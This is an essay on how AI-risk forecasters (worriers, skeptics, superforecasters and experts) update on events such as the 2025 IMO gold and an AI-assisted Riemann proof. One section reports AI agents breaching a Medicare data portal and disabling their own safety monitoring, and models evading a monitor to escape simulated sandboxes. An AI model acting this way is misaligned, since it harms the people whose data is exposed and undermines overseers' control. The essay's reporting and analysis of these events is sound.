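Two prominent worriers, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also put probabilities on the Olympiad result, and one of them wrote down what he would conclude from it. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to be more sudden and harder to predict than Christiano did. In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at less than 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16%. Their estimates differed by a factor of about two, while those of the tournament's experts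 and superforecasters differed by a factor of almost four. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast for the first gold medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI tested its model under the rules for human contestants, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The company described the model as general-purpose and not built for the Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result a few days later.

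The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's estimate as on Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, meaning that it should double the odds an observer gives to Yudkowsky's general view over Christiano's. An observer who had thought the two views equally credible would now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one, which still leaves considerable doubt.

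Christiano also said in advance that the result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. The first change doubles the odds, and the second slightly more than doubles them. Few people in this debate have published such a specific commitment about a public event, and anyone can now compare it with what he believes.

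That comparison needs care because some of the surprise came before the 2025 result. An AI had already reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* treats the 2025 result as fulfilling potential that was already visible. Models released before the contest also did fairly well when tested on its problems. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one medium-difficulty problem and got substantial partial credit on two others when given four attempts.

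Someone who followed the field closely might therefore say truthfully that the gold medal didn't change their view, even if their view had shifted by as much as they predicted in 2022. The shift would have been gradual, as each new model made the medal more likely. Asking people how they reacted to an event will miss a gradual shift, so researchers have to compare forecasts made before the event looked likely with forecasts made after it happened.

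### Which of the 2023 cruxes have come true

The participants in the 2023 collaboration made predictions of this kind about 33 possible events up to 2030. By December 2026, nearly half of that period had passed. The table lists some of the events whose status is now reasonably clear, or unclear in an instructive way, with the groups' median answers from 2023. In each pair of chances, the worriers' figure comes first. In each pair of catastrophe risks, the first figure is the risk if the event happens and the second is the risk if it doesn't.

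| Event by 2030 | December 2026 | Chance given | Worriers' risk | Skeptics' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems | Met | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Arguable | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Arguable | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
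| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities | Partial evidence | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | Not met | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause lasts six months | Not met | 5% / 3% | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Not met | 12% / 5% | 10% / 26% | 0.05% / 0.11% |

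The mathematical question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, and the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Under the question's rules, an AI counts as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. Researchers at Open Philanthropy were supposed to decide whether a solution qualified, but it is hard to see how they could reject this one.

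Few participants expected this, and oddly the median skeptic thought it twice as likely as the median worrier did. The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, were also surprised. In 2025, about a year before AI substantially assisted in solving a Millennium Prize problem, the median expert gave a 60% chance of that happening by 2040, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

By their own account, this should hardly change either camp's view of the risk. At least half of the skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts at all, and the median worrier would have been slightly reassured. If these participants have instead become much more worried, they are like Carlsmith's forecaster. If they haven't, the skeptics can point out that they said in advance they were not waiting for mathematical ability. Only a new survey of the same 22 people could show whether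 their views have changed.

The coding question is harder to judge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is far longer than 10,000 lines, but it is not ordinary software, and one success doesn't show that an AI can do this reliably. The answer matters more to worriers than the answer to the mathematical question, since their median forecast was 25% if AI could write such code and 16% if it couldn't.

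The question about developers disabling an AI lists behaviors that count as seeking power, including hacking without instructions and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. These incidents arguably fit the list, but stopping an agent's current task is not obviously an attempt to disable or destroy the whole system. A worrier who followed the medians in the table would put the risk at 30% or 18%, depending on how a panel interpreted that condition.

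Skeptics might reasonably see such incidents as the trivial cases they had in mind, while worriers might reasonably see them as early signs of what they feared. The Australian prime minister described the breach's direct effects as minor. It fell far short of the death or damage thresholds in the project's question about escalating disasters, one of the events that would have alarmed skeptics most.

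The strongest convergent crux, an evaluator's finding of dangerous autonomous abilities, requires tests in real-world conditions or a close simulation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. This result is relevant to whether models can avoid control, but it doesn't show that a model could gather resources and copy itself outside the laboratory.

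If evaluators have still not reported these abilities, part of the expected change in forecasts should already have happened. Yael, one of the worriers, gave such a report a 31.5% chance by the end of 2030, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 30.5% with the report and 19.4% without it. Suppose Yael thought the report equally likely to come in either half of that period, and the first half passes without it. The chance that it comes in the second half is then 15.75 ÷ 84.25, or about 19%, and Yael's forecast of catastrophe should have fallen from 22.9% to about 21.5%. The drop should be smaller if Yael expected the report to come late, when models would be more capable.

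Several events that would have reassured worriers have not happened. AI investment, instead of collapsing, has grown so much that Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, expects data center construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. The US government has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies and has not legally required them to test models. Worriers had given mandatory testing an 80% chance by 2030, and skeptics 10%. This was one of the project's widest disagreements about a near-term event, but neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on mandatory testing.

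The questions about each camp's own peers remain open. The one about superforecasters can't be answered before 2030, because it depends on a new survey that year.

### A panel that answers the same question again

LEAP comes closer to measuring changes of mind because its participants can answer the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The participants are 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. Early waves of questions covered AI progress, scientific discovery and AI adoption, and later waves covered subjects such as robotics, security and the automation of AI research.

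The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave of summer 2025. The question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

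The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", which 43% of them put first. The share of experts who did so rose from 38% to 53%. The public hardly moved, so it ended up further from the experts than it had started.

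This is a clearer case of convergence than anything in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 collaboration, and it happened without an organized debate. The most likely cause is nine months of AI news, although the panel has no comparison group that missed the news. Because the question wording was the same both times, the change is easier to trust than either forecast alone. If bad wording raises everyone's answers equally in both waves, it doesn't affect the measured change.

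But the averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. The decreases are surprising, because AI came to look more important to most observers over that year. Some of the forecasters who lowered their answers may have had good reasons, but others probably couldn't remember how they had used the scale the first time. Such inconsistency would also account for part of the upward movement.

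On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. METR measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected this limit to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected it to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

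Each group's median forecaster also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal five years later than the tournament's experts did. The experts in the two studies are different people, which may partly explain the reversal. Still, superforecasters who underestimated AI more in 2022 seem to have noticed and adjusted.

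That doesn't mean they have become worriers, because Silver's scale measures how important a technology is, not whether its effects are good or bad. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The economic study's findings about disagreement within scenarios also suggest that a group can raise its forecasts of AI's abilities and importance a good deal and still be optimistic about the results.

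### When the assumed ability had already arrived

In a study published in 2025, the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked participants to assume that an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, an event that soon proved to have happened. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% on the further assumption that companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers screened orders for synthetic genetic material.

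Most of the experts didn't expect an AI to reach this level until after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. A consistent expert who learned only this would have changed their forecast to 1.5%, or lower if safeguards were in place.

There is a good reason not to apply that rule mechanically. Someone who expects AI to gain an ability in the 2030s will picture it alongside the many other abilities AI will probably have by then. If it arrives years early, those other abilities may be missing, which would make the event less alarming than the one the forecaster assumed. For instance, an AI that passes a written test about laboratory work may not be able to guide a beginner through the work. The same may be true of Olympiad medals and famous theorems. Many people once took them as signs of generally human-level AI, but revised that view when AI excelled at mathematics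 before it could do other things.

A forecaster who changes their mind less than they said they would may have learned that the milestone meant less than they thought, or may be making excuses to keep an old opinion, and it is difficult to tell which. Writing down the reasons for a conditional forecast helps, because others can then check whether those reasons still hold. For example, an expert who had written that a test mattered because it showed practical skill would next have to look at evidence about practical skill.

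The institute collected such evidence in its follow-up, which used the laboratory trial with novices described earlier. By the end, forecasts of biological risk were closer together. Forecasters usually underestimate AI, but trials of this kind have been an exception.

### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

Experts and superforecasters have been fairly close on biological risk, even though similar groups differed eightfold on extinction from AI in 2022. The most obvious difference between the two questions is how long an argument each requires. To forecast AI's effect on epidemics, people can start with known pathogens, past outbreaks and attempted attacks, then estimate how much one new tool would change the risk. They have no such starting point for extinction from AI by 2100, and have to consider decades of inventions and government responses that nobody can describe yet.

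Feedback probably matters too. Forecasters have more reason to stay close to the evidence when a wrong answer could soon embarrass them than when the question is about 2100. Karger and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lack of movement in the 2022 tournament.

A short deadline isn't enough to make the camps agree, even on narrow questions. Of four such questions due by 2030, the 2023 camps gave nearly the same forecasts for whether AI would write long programs without bugs (65% and 70%) and for an armed conflict between China and Taiwan (30% and 25%). They were far apart on mandatory testing (80% and 10%) and on whether technology and communications companies would make up more than 70% of the S&P 500 (20% and 1%). The camps agreed where both could extend a familiar trend or had long followed the subject, but disagreed where the answer depended on how strongly AI would affect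 companies or governments.

The biological study also shows less disagreement because of how the institute chose its participants. It recruited the 2023 camps because they disagreed about AI, but it recruited the biological experts for their knowledge of biology. A study that paired the people most and least worried about engineered epidemics would find a larger gap on the same question. The low percentages also make the disagreement look smaller, since 0.3% and 1.5% seem close but differ by a factor of five.

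Agreement on a narrow question can still be useful. If both sides accept that a certain AI ability would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic and that safeguards would remove most of the increase, they can support the safeguards without resolving their other disagreements. However, this won't bring them much closer to agreement on existential catastrophe. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a disaster, but it would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive, and skeptics mostly doubt the further steps that would lead to an existential catastrophe.

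## Which disagreements are about facts, evidence or values

A skeptic and a worrier who disagree about whether to slow AI down may expect different things to happen, trust different kinds of evidence, or want different things. Shared scenarios work best on disagreements about what will happen, because events can eventually settle them. Scenarios help less when two people would interpret the same events differently, and they can't resolve a disagreement over whether a known risk is worth taking.

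- A factual dispute is about what will happen, such as whether AI will develop goals that endanger people.
- An evidential dispute is about what counts as a good reason to expect something, such as whether a theoretical argument should outweigh the historical record.
- A value dispute is about which outcomes are bad, how bad they are, and how much risk is acceptable.

One test is to imagine that two people agree on the probability of every event, including what would follow from every policy. If they would still want different policies, their dispute is about values; otherwise, it is about facts or evidence. It is about facts if both would accept the same observation as settling it, and about evidence if they would not. For example, a disagreement about whether a company will release a model by June is about facts, because both people will know the answer in June. A disagreement about whether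 a certain kind of theoretical argument ever predicts anything is about evidence, and may last for decades even between people who have read the same argument.

### Four disputes about what will happen

Most of the written debate in the 2023 project concerned four factual questions: how soon AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, whether it will acquire dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

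Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year, if ever, participants would agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among worriers and 2450 among skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

Both camps expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, because it cost too much or because people had decided against it. The median worrier gave this a 4% chance. Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet. Two said in interviews that they expected limited gains from reading text, but would rethink their views on AI progress if AI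 could learn from sensory data much as humans do. This disagreement is factual, and it is especially useful because it identifies a development to look for.

The dispute about goals produced the largest differences. The survey split the risk of extinction by 2100 by cause. The median worrier gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause it, about 800 times the median skeptic's figure. The median worrier gave a 0.5% chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction, about 18 times the median skeptic's 0.03%. Skeptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing people, and that training on human data would pass on human values. Stella, a worrier, replied that a system can learn to imitate people without thinking as they do, and may then behave quite differently in situations its training didn't cover.

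At least one skeptic's low forecast came mainly from doubts other than whether AI would be hostile. Gus thought there was a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and suspected that other skeptics would find this high, but put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. If catastrophe could happen only this way, Gus must have put the chance of everything else it required at about 3%, including that such an AI would exist by 2100 and would succeed. Persuading Gus that hostile goals were certain would then raise the forecast only to about 3%.

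Claire, a skeptic, pointed to Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in Arctic Canada accessible only by air or sea, to show how difficult it would be to kill everyone. Ike noted that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level. If everyone else died, more than seven million people would still be alive. Riley, a worrier, thought a very advanced technological civilization that didn't care about the consequences could cause extinction with the equivalent of a small laboratory.

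Pascal, another worrier, made this dispute more precise by asking whether skeptics would change their forecasts if they were convinced that an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes. Claire, who had compared people to ants that nobody bothers to wipe out, thought people might get rid of the ants after all if doing so took so few resources. Pascal said their own view would change if they saw evidence that extermination would always be difficult.

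Pascal then tied the answer to economic growth. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, output would grow about 66-fold, and Pascal doubted that extermination would cost so little without radically new technology. At 30% a year, output would grow about 2,600-fold, and Pascal thought such a low cost fairly likely. The two sides had found a condition that mattered to both, but the project never collected forecasts on it.

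The fourth question was whether society would respond well enough. James, a skeptic, compared people to an immune system that reacts when AI does something harmful. Worriers answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments have handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly. James also described a "warning paradox". James's forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers' forecasts were high, since alarmed people are more likely to fix the problem. Someone who reasons this way should become more worried if the researchers relax for no good reason.

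### Which claim is the extraordinary one

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI will soon wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worriers thought it extraordinary to claim that people will go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than they are. This difference matches the opposite chains of steps the camps described, one leading to extinction and the other to survival.

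In a recorded call, Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a worrier, discussed why they disagreed so much. Wesley described a car with a stuck accelerator and no brakes. The driver has managed to steer so far, so an observer who predicts from that record alone will expect this to continue. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but argued that forecasting extinction by 2100 is like predicting that the car will crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Blake suspected that people choose that stretch because it matches their own lifetimes, much as people once put the Earth at the center of the universe.

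Blake argued more broadly that the world is too complex for such theories to predict. On the forum, Blake cited earlier fears about overpopulation, Halley's comet and the Y2K bug, which had sounded reasonable to many people at the time. These cases show that intelligent people can construct convincing stories of disaster. They are weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of it.

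Wesley asked why complexity should make people safer. An unpredictable future could turn out badly in unforeseen ways as easily as it could turn out well, and most random rearrangements of the world would leave no humans alive.

Two people can agree about every scenario anyone has described and still differ almost tenfold in their estimates of total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that both see a 10% chance of the future resembling one of the described scenarios, and think a fifth of those scenarios end in catastrophe. That contributes 2 percentage points of risk. If one person thinks 0.1% of the undescribed futures end in catastrophe and the other thinks 20% do, their totals are about 2.1% and 20%. Discussing more scenarios would narrow this gap only by reducing the share of the future that remains undescribed.

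On the call, Wesley also couldn't see how Blake's beliefs fit together. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were good enough and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake conceded that these beliefs might seem inconsistent, and expected safeguards to be "haphazard and partially effective". The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this was perhaps a fair description. Wesley thought most of their disagreements couldn't be resolved by forecasts.

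### Who has to prove what

Readers took up the same dispute when the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the project on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that worriers rely on long theoretical arguments because their position requires them, not because they like them. Nobody has built artificial general intelligence, cheap and easily copied technology that kills more than a million people, or a supply chain that could run without humans. Skeptics can point to this record, while worriers have to explain why the future will be different.

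Another reader accepted the explanation but didn't think it was an excuse. This reader said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably no exception. The reader also suspected worriers of bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. The superforecasters had little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%.

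How much weight the failed persuasion deserves depends on whether people who are good at short-range questions are also good at judging arguments about unprecedented events. The camps dispute this too, so relying on one side's judgment to decide whose judgment to trust would be circular. Each camp did something similar when it said it would learn most from its own peers changing their minds.

"Burden of proof" can also mean two things. A forecaster deciding between 1% and 10% has to weigh the historical record against the arguments, and saying that the other side must prove its case doesn't help. A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system does need a rule about whether developers must show that the system is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. The right rule depends on whether a disaster or a needless delay would be the worse mistake, which is a question of values.

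### What AI experts have heard of

The 2023 skeptics knew the opposing arguments well, but many AI experts may not. In a 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and how they responded to common arguments. Their views fell into two clusters, AI as a tool that people can control and AI as an agent that they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which Eve and Wesley had argued about for days in the 2023 project. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

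This might mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, but it could equally mean that people who already worry are more likely to read about the subject. The 2023 skeptics hardly changed their minds after studying the arguments, but experts who have never thought about the question might be easier to persuade.

In the same survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a judgment about what deserves attention, and people can agree on it even if one puts the risk at 1% and another at 25%.

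### How the definition of disaster changes the gap

The gap between skeptics and worriers depends partly on which outcome they are forecasting. The table gives each group's median forecasts for four outcomes, from narrowest to broadest.

| Outcome | Worriers | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
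| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Three of the six bad outcomes are extinction caused by people misusing AI, by an AI acting intentionally, or by accident. The fourth is a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. The other two are very low well-being, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI without human direction. "Very low" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 for 2020 to 2022.

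When the question changes from existential catastrophe to the death of 60% of humanity, the ratio between the camps' forecasts falls by a factor of five, but the gap widens from 20 to 31 percentage points. Skeptics thought mass death was much more likely than extinction, but still very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive an AI catastrophe, and the 31-point gap supports that conclusion. Blake's forecast for 60% deaths was 1.5%. Wesley inferred from this that the difficulty of killing the last survivors explained little of their disagreement.

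The survey also asked about good outcomes, which the worriers thought more likely. They gave a median 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would be in use and people in the median country would rate their lives above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for skeptics. Skeptics gave a median 25.5% chance of a middling result, with ratings between 4 and 8, compared with 10% for worriers. The worriers expected AI to change life enormously, for better or worse, while the skeptics expected less change.

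### Why the thousand-year agreement is misleading

The camps look closest in the bottom row of the table, which gives the median chance that at least one of the six outcomes would happen in the next thousand years as 40% for worriers and 30% for skeptics. These figures are derived from a question about the chance that none would happen, where the medians were 60% and 70%. Even here, at least three-quarters of the worriers gave a higher chance of at least one outcome than the median skeptic did. The camps also expected these outcomes at very different times.

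| Period in which a bad outcome occurs | Worriers | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Worriers placed about nine-tenths of their total risk before 2100, compared with about a fifth for skeptics. If none of these things has happened by 2100, the figures imply a risk over the following century of roughly 5% for worriers and 13% for skeptics, so the skeptics would then expect the higher risk. These calculations are rough because the skeptics' three medians add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole period was 30%.

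Pascal guessed in a forum discussion that this is because worriers think this century is unusually dangerous, while skeptics expect the risk to stay fairly steady from one century to the next. If humanity survives the arrival of superhuman AI, a worrier may conclude that people have learned to control it. A skeptic who expects superhuman AI to arrive much later will think the dangerous period is still to come.

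Two people who agree that AI has about a one-in-three chance of eventually doing terrible harm have reason to support long-term research into making it safe. They may still disagree about emergency measures, because one thinks there are decades left to act and the other thinks there are centuries. This disagreement is about facts, even though it looks like a difference in how much they care.

### What is bad, and how much risk to accept

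Some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed on every probability. Rosenberg and colleagues report that some participants didn't necessarily think it would be bad for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world. One skeptic, who was sure that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, would in most situations be upset if it didn't. This skeptic expected the AI to have learned human values from its training, so this attitude depended partly on a factual belief. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves, however kind and competent an AI ruler might be, would object to the AI taking power even if that belief were correct.

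Values also determine which row of the first table matters most. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think the death of 60% of them is more than half as bad as the death of everyone. Someone who also counts future generations will think extinction is far worse, because a surviving 40% could rebuild. These two people could agree on every number in the table and still want to spend money on preventing different dangers.

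Another question is how much risk to accept. Blake argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high. The skeptics as a group also listed caution about unlikely but terrible outcomes among the worriers' best arguments, much more than the worriers did.

Whether someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should support the same policy depends on what the policy costs. Suppose it would halve the risk. By the second person's estimate, it removes 12.5 percentage points, and by the first person's, half a point. If both weigh costs against expected harm, the person at 25% should accept any cost up to 12.5% of the harm the catastrophe would do, and the person at 1% any cost up to 0.5%. They will agree to such a policy if it costs less than 0.5% of that harm and disagree if it costs between 0.5% and 12.5%. Both might well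 accept the cost of tests for dangerous abilities, but they might not both accept the cost of a ten-year ban on training new models.

Blake may have been thinking only of measures with acceptable downsides, in which case the remark is consistent with ordinary weighing of downsides against benefits. Or Blake may have meant that any risk above some level demands every possible effort. That would be a distinct view about risk, and many people with the same forecast would reject it.

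### Policy preferences and economic forecasts

The 2026 economic study allows a partial comparison between what people expect and what they want. Karger and colleagues described six policies and asked whether the US should adopt them. For five of these policies, the table shows the share of each group in favor.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
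| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed federal job | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

All four groups favored retraining and better unemployment insurance. They disagreed most about a job guarantee that would offer any adult work at $15 an hour or more with full benefits. The public was about four times as likely as economists to support it, although the two groups' median forecasts of growth to 2030 were nearly identical.

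Economists' preferences didn't simply follow their own forecasts either. They expected the job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other listed policy, yet few wanted it. Most supported the changes to unemployment insurance, which would pay displaced workers 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months, even though they forecast no effect on growth or participation. Some said they valued the insurance as a social stabilizer.

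The study doesn't establish that these disagreements are about values, because growth and participation are only two of a policy's effects. An economist and a member of the public might both want displaced workers to live decently but disagree about whether a job guarantee would produce useful work or waste money. To apply the test properly, the researchers would have had to ask about every effect that people cared about.

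Participants also said how much they supported each policy without assuming any particular level of AI progress. Several economists wrote that rapid progress might overwhelm retraining programs because AI would advance faster than people could learn new skills. Asking about support under each scenario would show whether a policy's opponents would accept it if its supporters' expectations came true. The policies were mostly about jobs and income, so the answers provide little evidence of how much people would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

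### Opponents who listed their common ground

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years, with human extinction as one possible ending. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, writers from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on.

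They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches a very high level, which they called strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that it would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived and came into use in the near future. This is the kind of shared conditional forecast that the scenario method is meant to find, though it has no numbers. They also agreed that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems.

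They agreed on policies that included more transparency and auditing, making governments better able to follow what AI companies are doing, and watching for any company secretly using AI to build much more powerful AI. Their remaining disagreements were largely factual, about whether strong AGI is coming soon and whether AI's effects will be abrupt or gradual.

The essay set out shared positions without recording forecasts before and after the discussion, so it can't show whether either side moved or both held these views all along. It is useful because it separates the policies that depend on who is right about the next few years from those that don't. Transparency and auditing are also not very burdensome, relatively speaking, and people with very different forecasts should find it easiest to agree on such measures. The same writers could still disagree sharply about a more burdensome measure,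 such as a long pause in AI development.

### Whether facts and values can be separated

A critic might object that disputes can't be sorted this way because the facts already involve values. Requiring a collapse to last a million years before it counts as an existential catastrophe reflects a view about what matters. Standards of proof also depend on values, since a person who would regret a false alarm more than a missed warning will demand stronger evidence before calling AI dangerous.

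Both points are correct, but the distinction is still useful. Once a definition is fixed, people can forecast whether the event will happen without endorsing the definition. The 2023 participants did this for several definitions, and the results show how much each choice of definition matters. People can also state a probability without deciding whether it is high enough to justify action. Two people may disagree about whether to call a 2% risk "dangerous" or "safe", but that disagreement over the word disappears if both write down 2%.

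Disagreements about facts are harder to separate from disagreements about values when people can't agree on how to describe what happened. Some skeptics thought humans and AI might gradually merge, which didn't fit the project's categories. Suppose that by 2300 nobody has a biological body, but everyone remembers a human childhood and considers themselves human. Two people could agree on every physical detail of that world and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. A more precise definition of extinction would make the question scorable, but people could still disagree about whether to welcome such a future.

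### What the studies did not measure

The 2023 project measured probabilities carefully, but its only evidence about values comes from remarks that participants happened to make. Participants weren't asked how much they cared about future generations, or what they would sacrifice to reduce the risk by a given amount. We therefore don't know how many skeptics shared Blake's view of a 1% risk, or whether worriers would sacrifice more than skeptics to reduce the risk even if their forecasts were the same.

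The reasons for the dispute over evidence are also unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email. It suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that worriers were more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the skeptics may have had more free time.

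No one checked whether the worriers also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. A reader on the forum pointed out that if they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be protecting an idea they are attached to. If they reason this way about everything, they could still be wrong, but they would not be treating AI as a special case. The institute would also like to know whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately. Researchers could test this with questions that resolve soon.

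Researchers could test values directly by giving both camps the same invented probabilities. For example, they could ask everyone to assume that the chance of extinction this century is 5%, and that a ten-year pause in AI development would halve it but sacrifice a stated amount of medical and economic progress. If skeptics and worriers supported the pause equally often, their real-world disagreement over pauses would probably come from their forecasts. If worriers still supported it much more often, better forecasts alone would not bring the two sides together.
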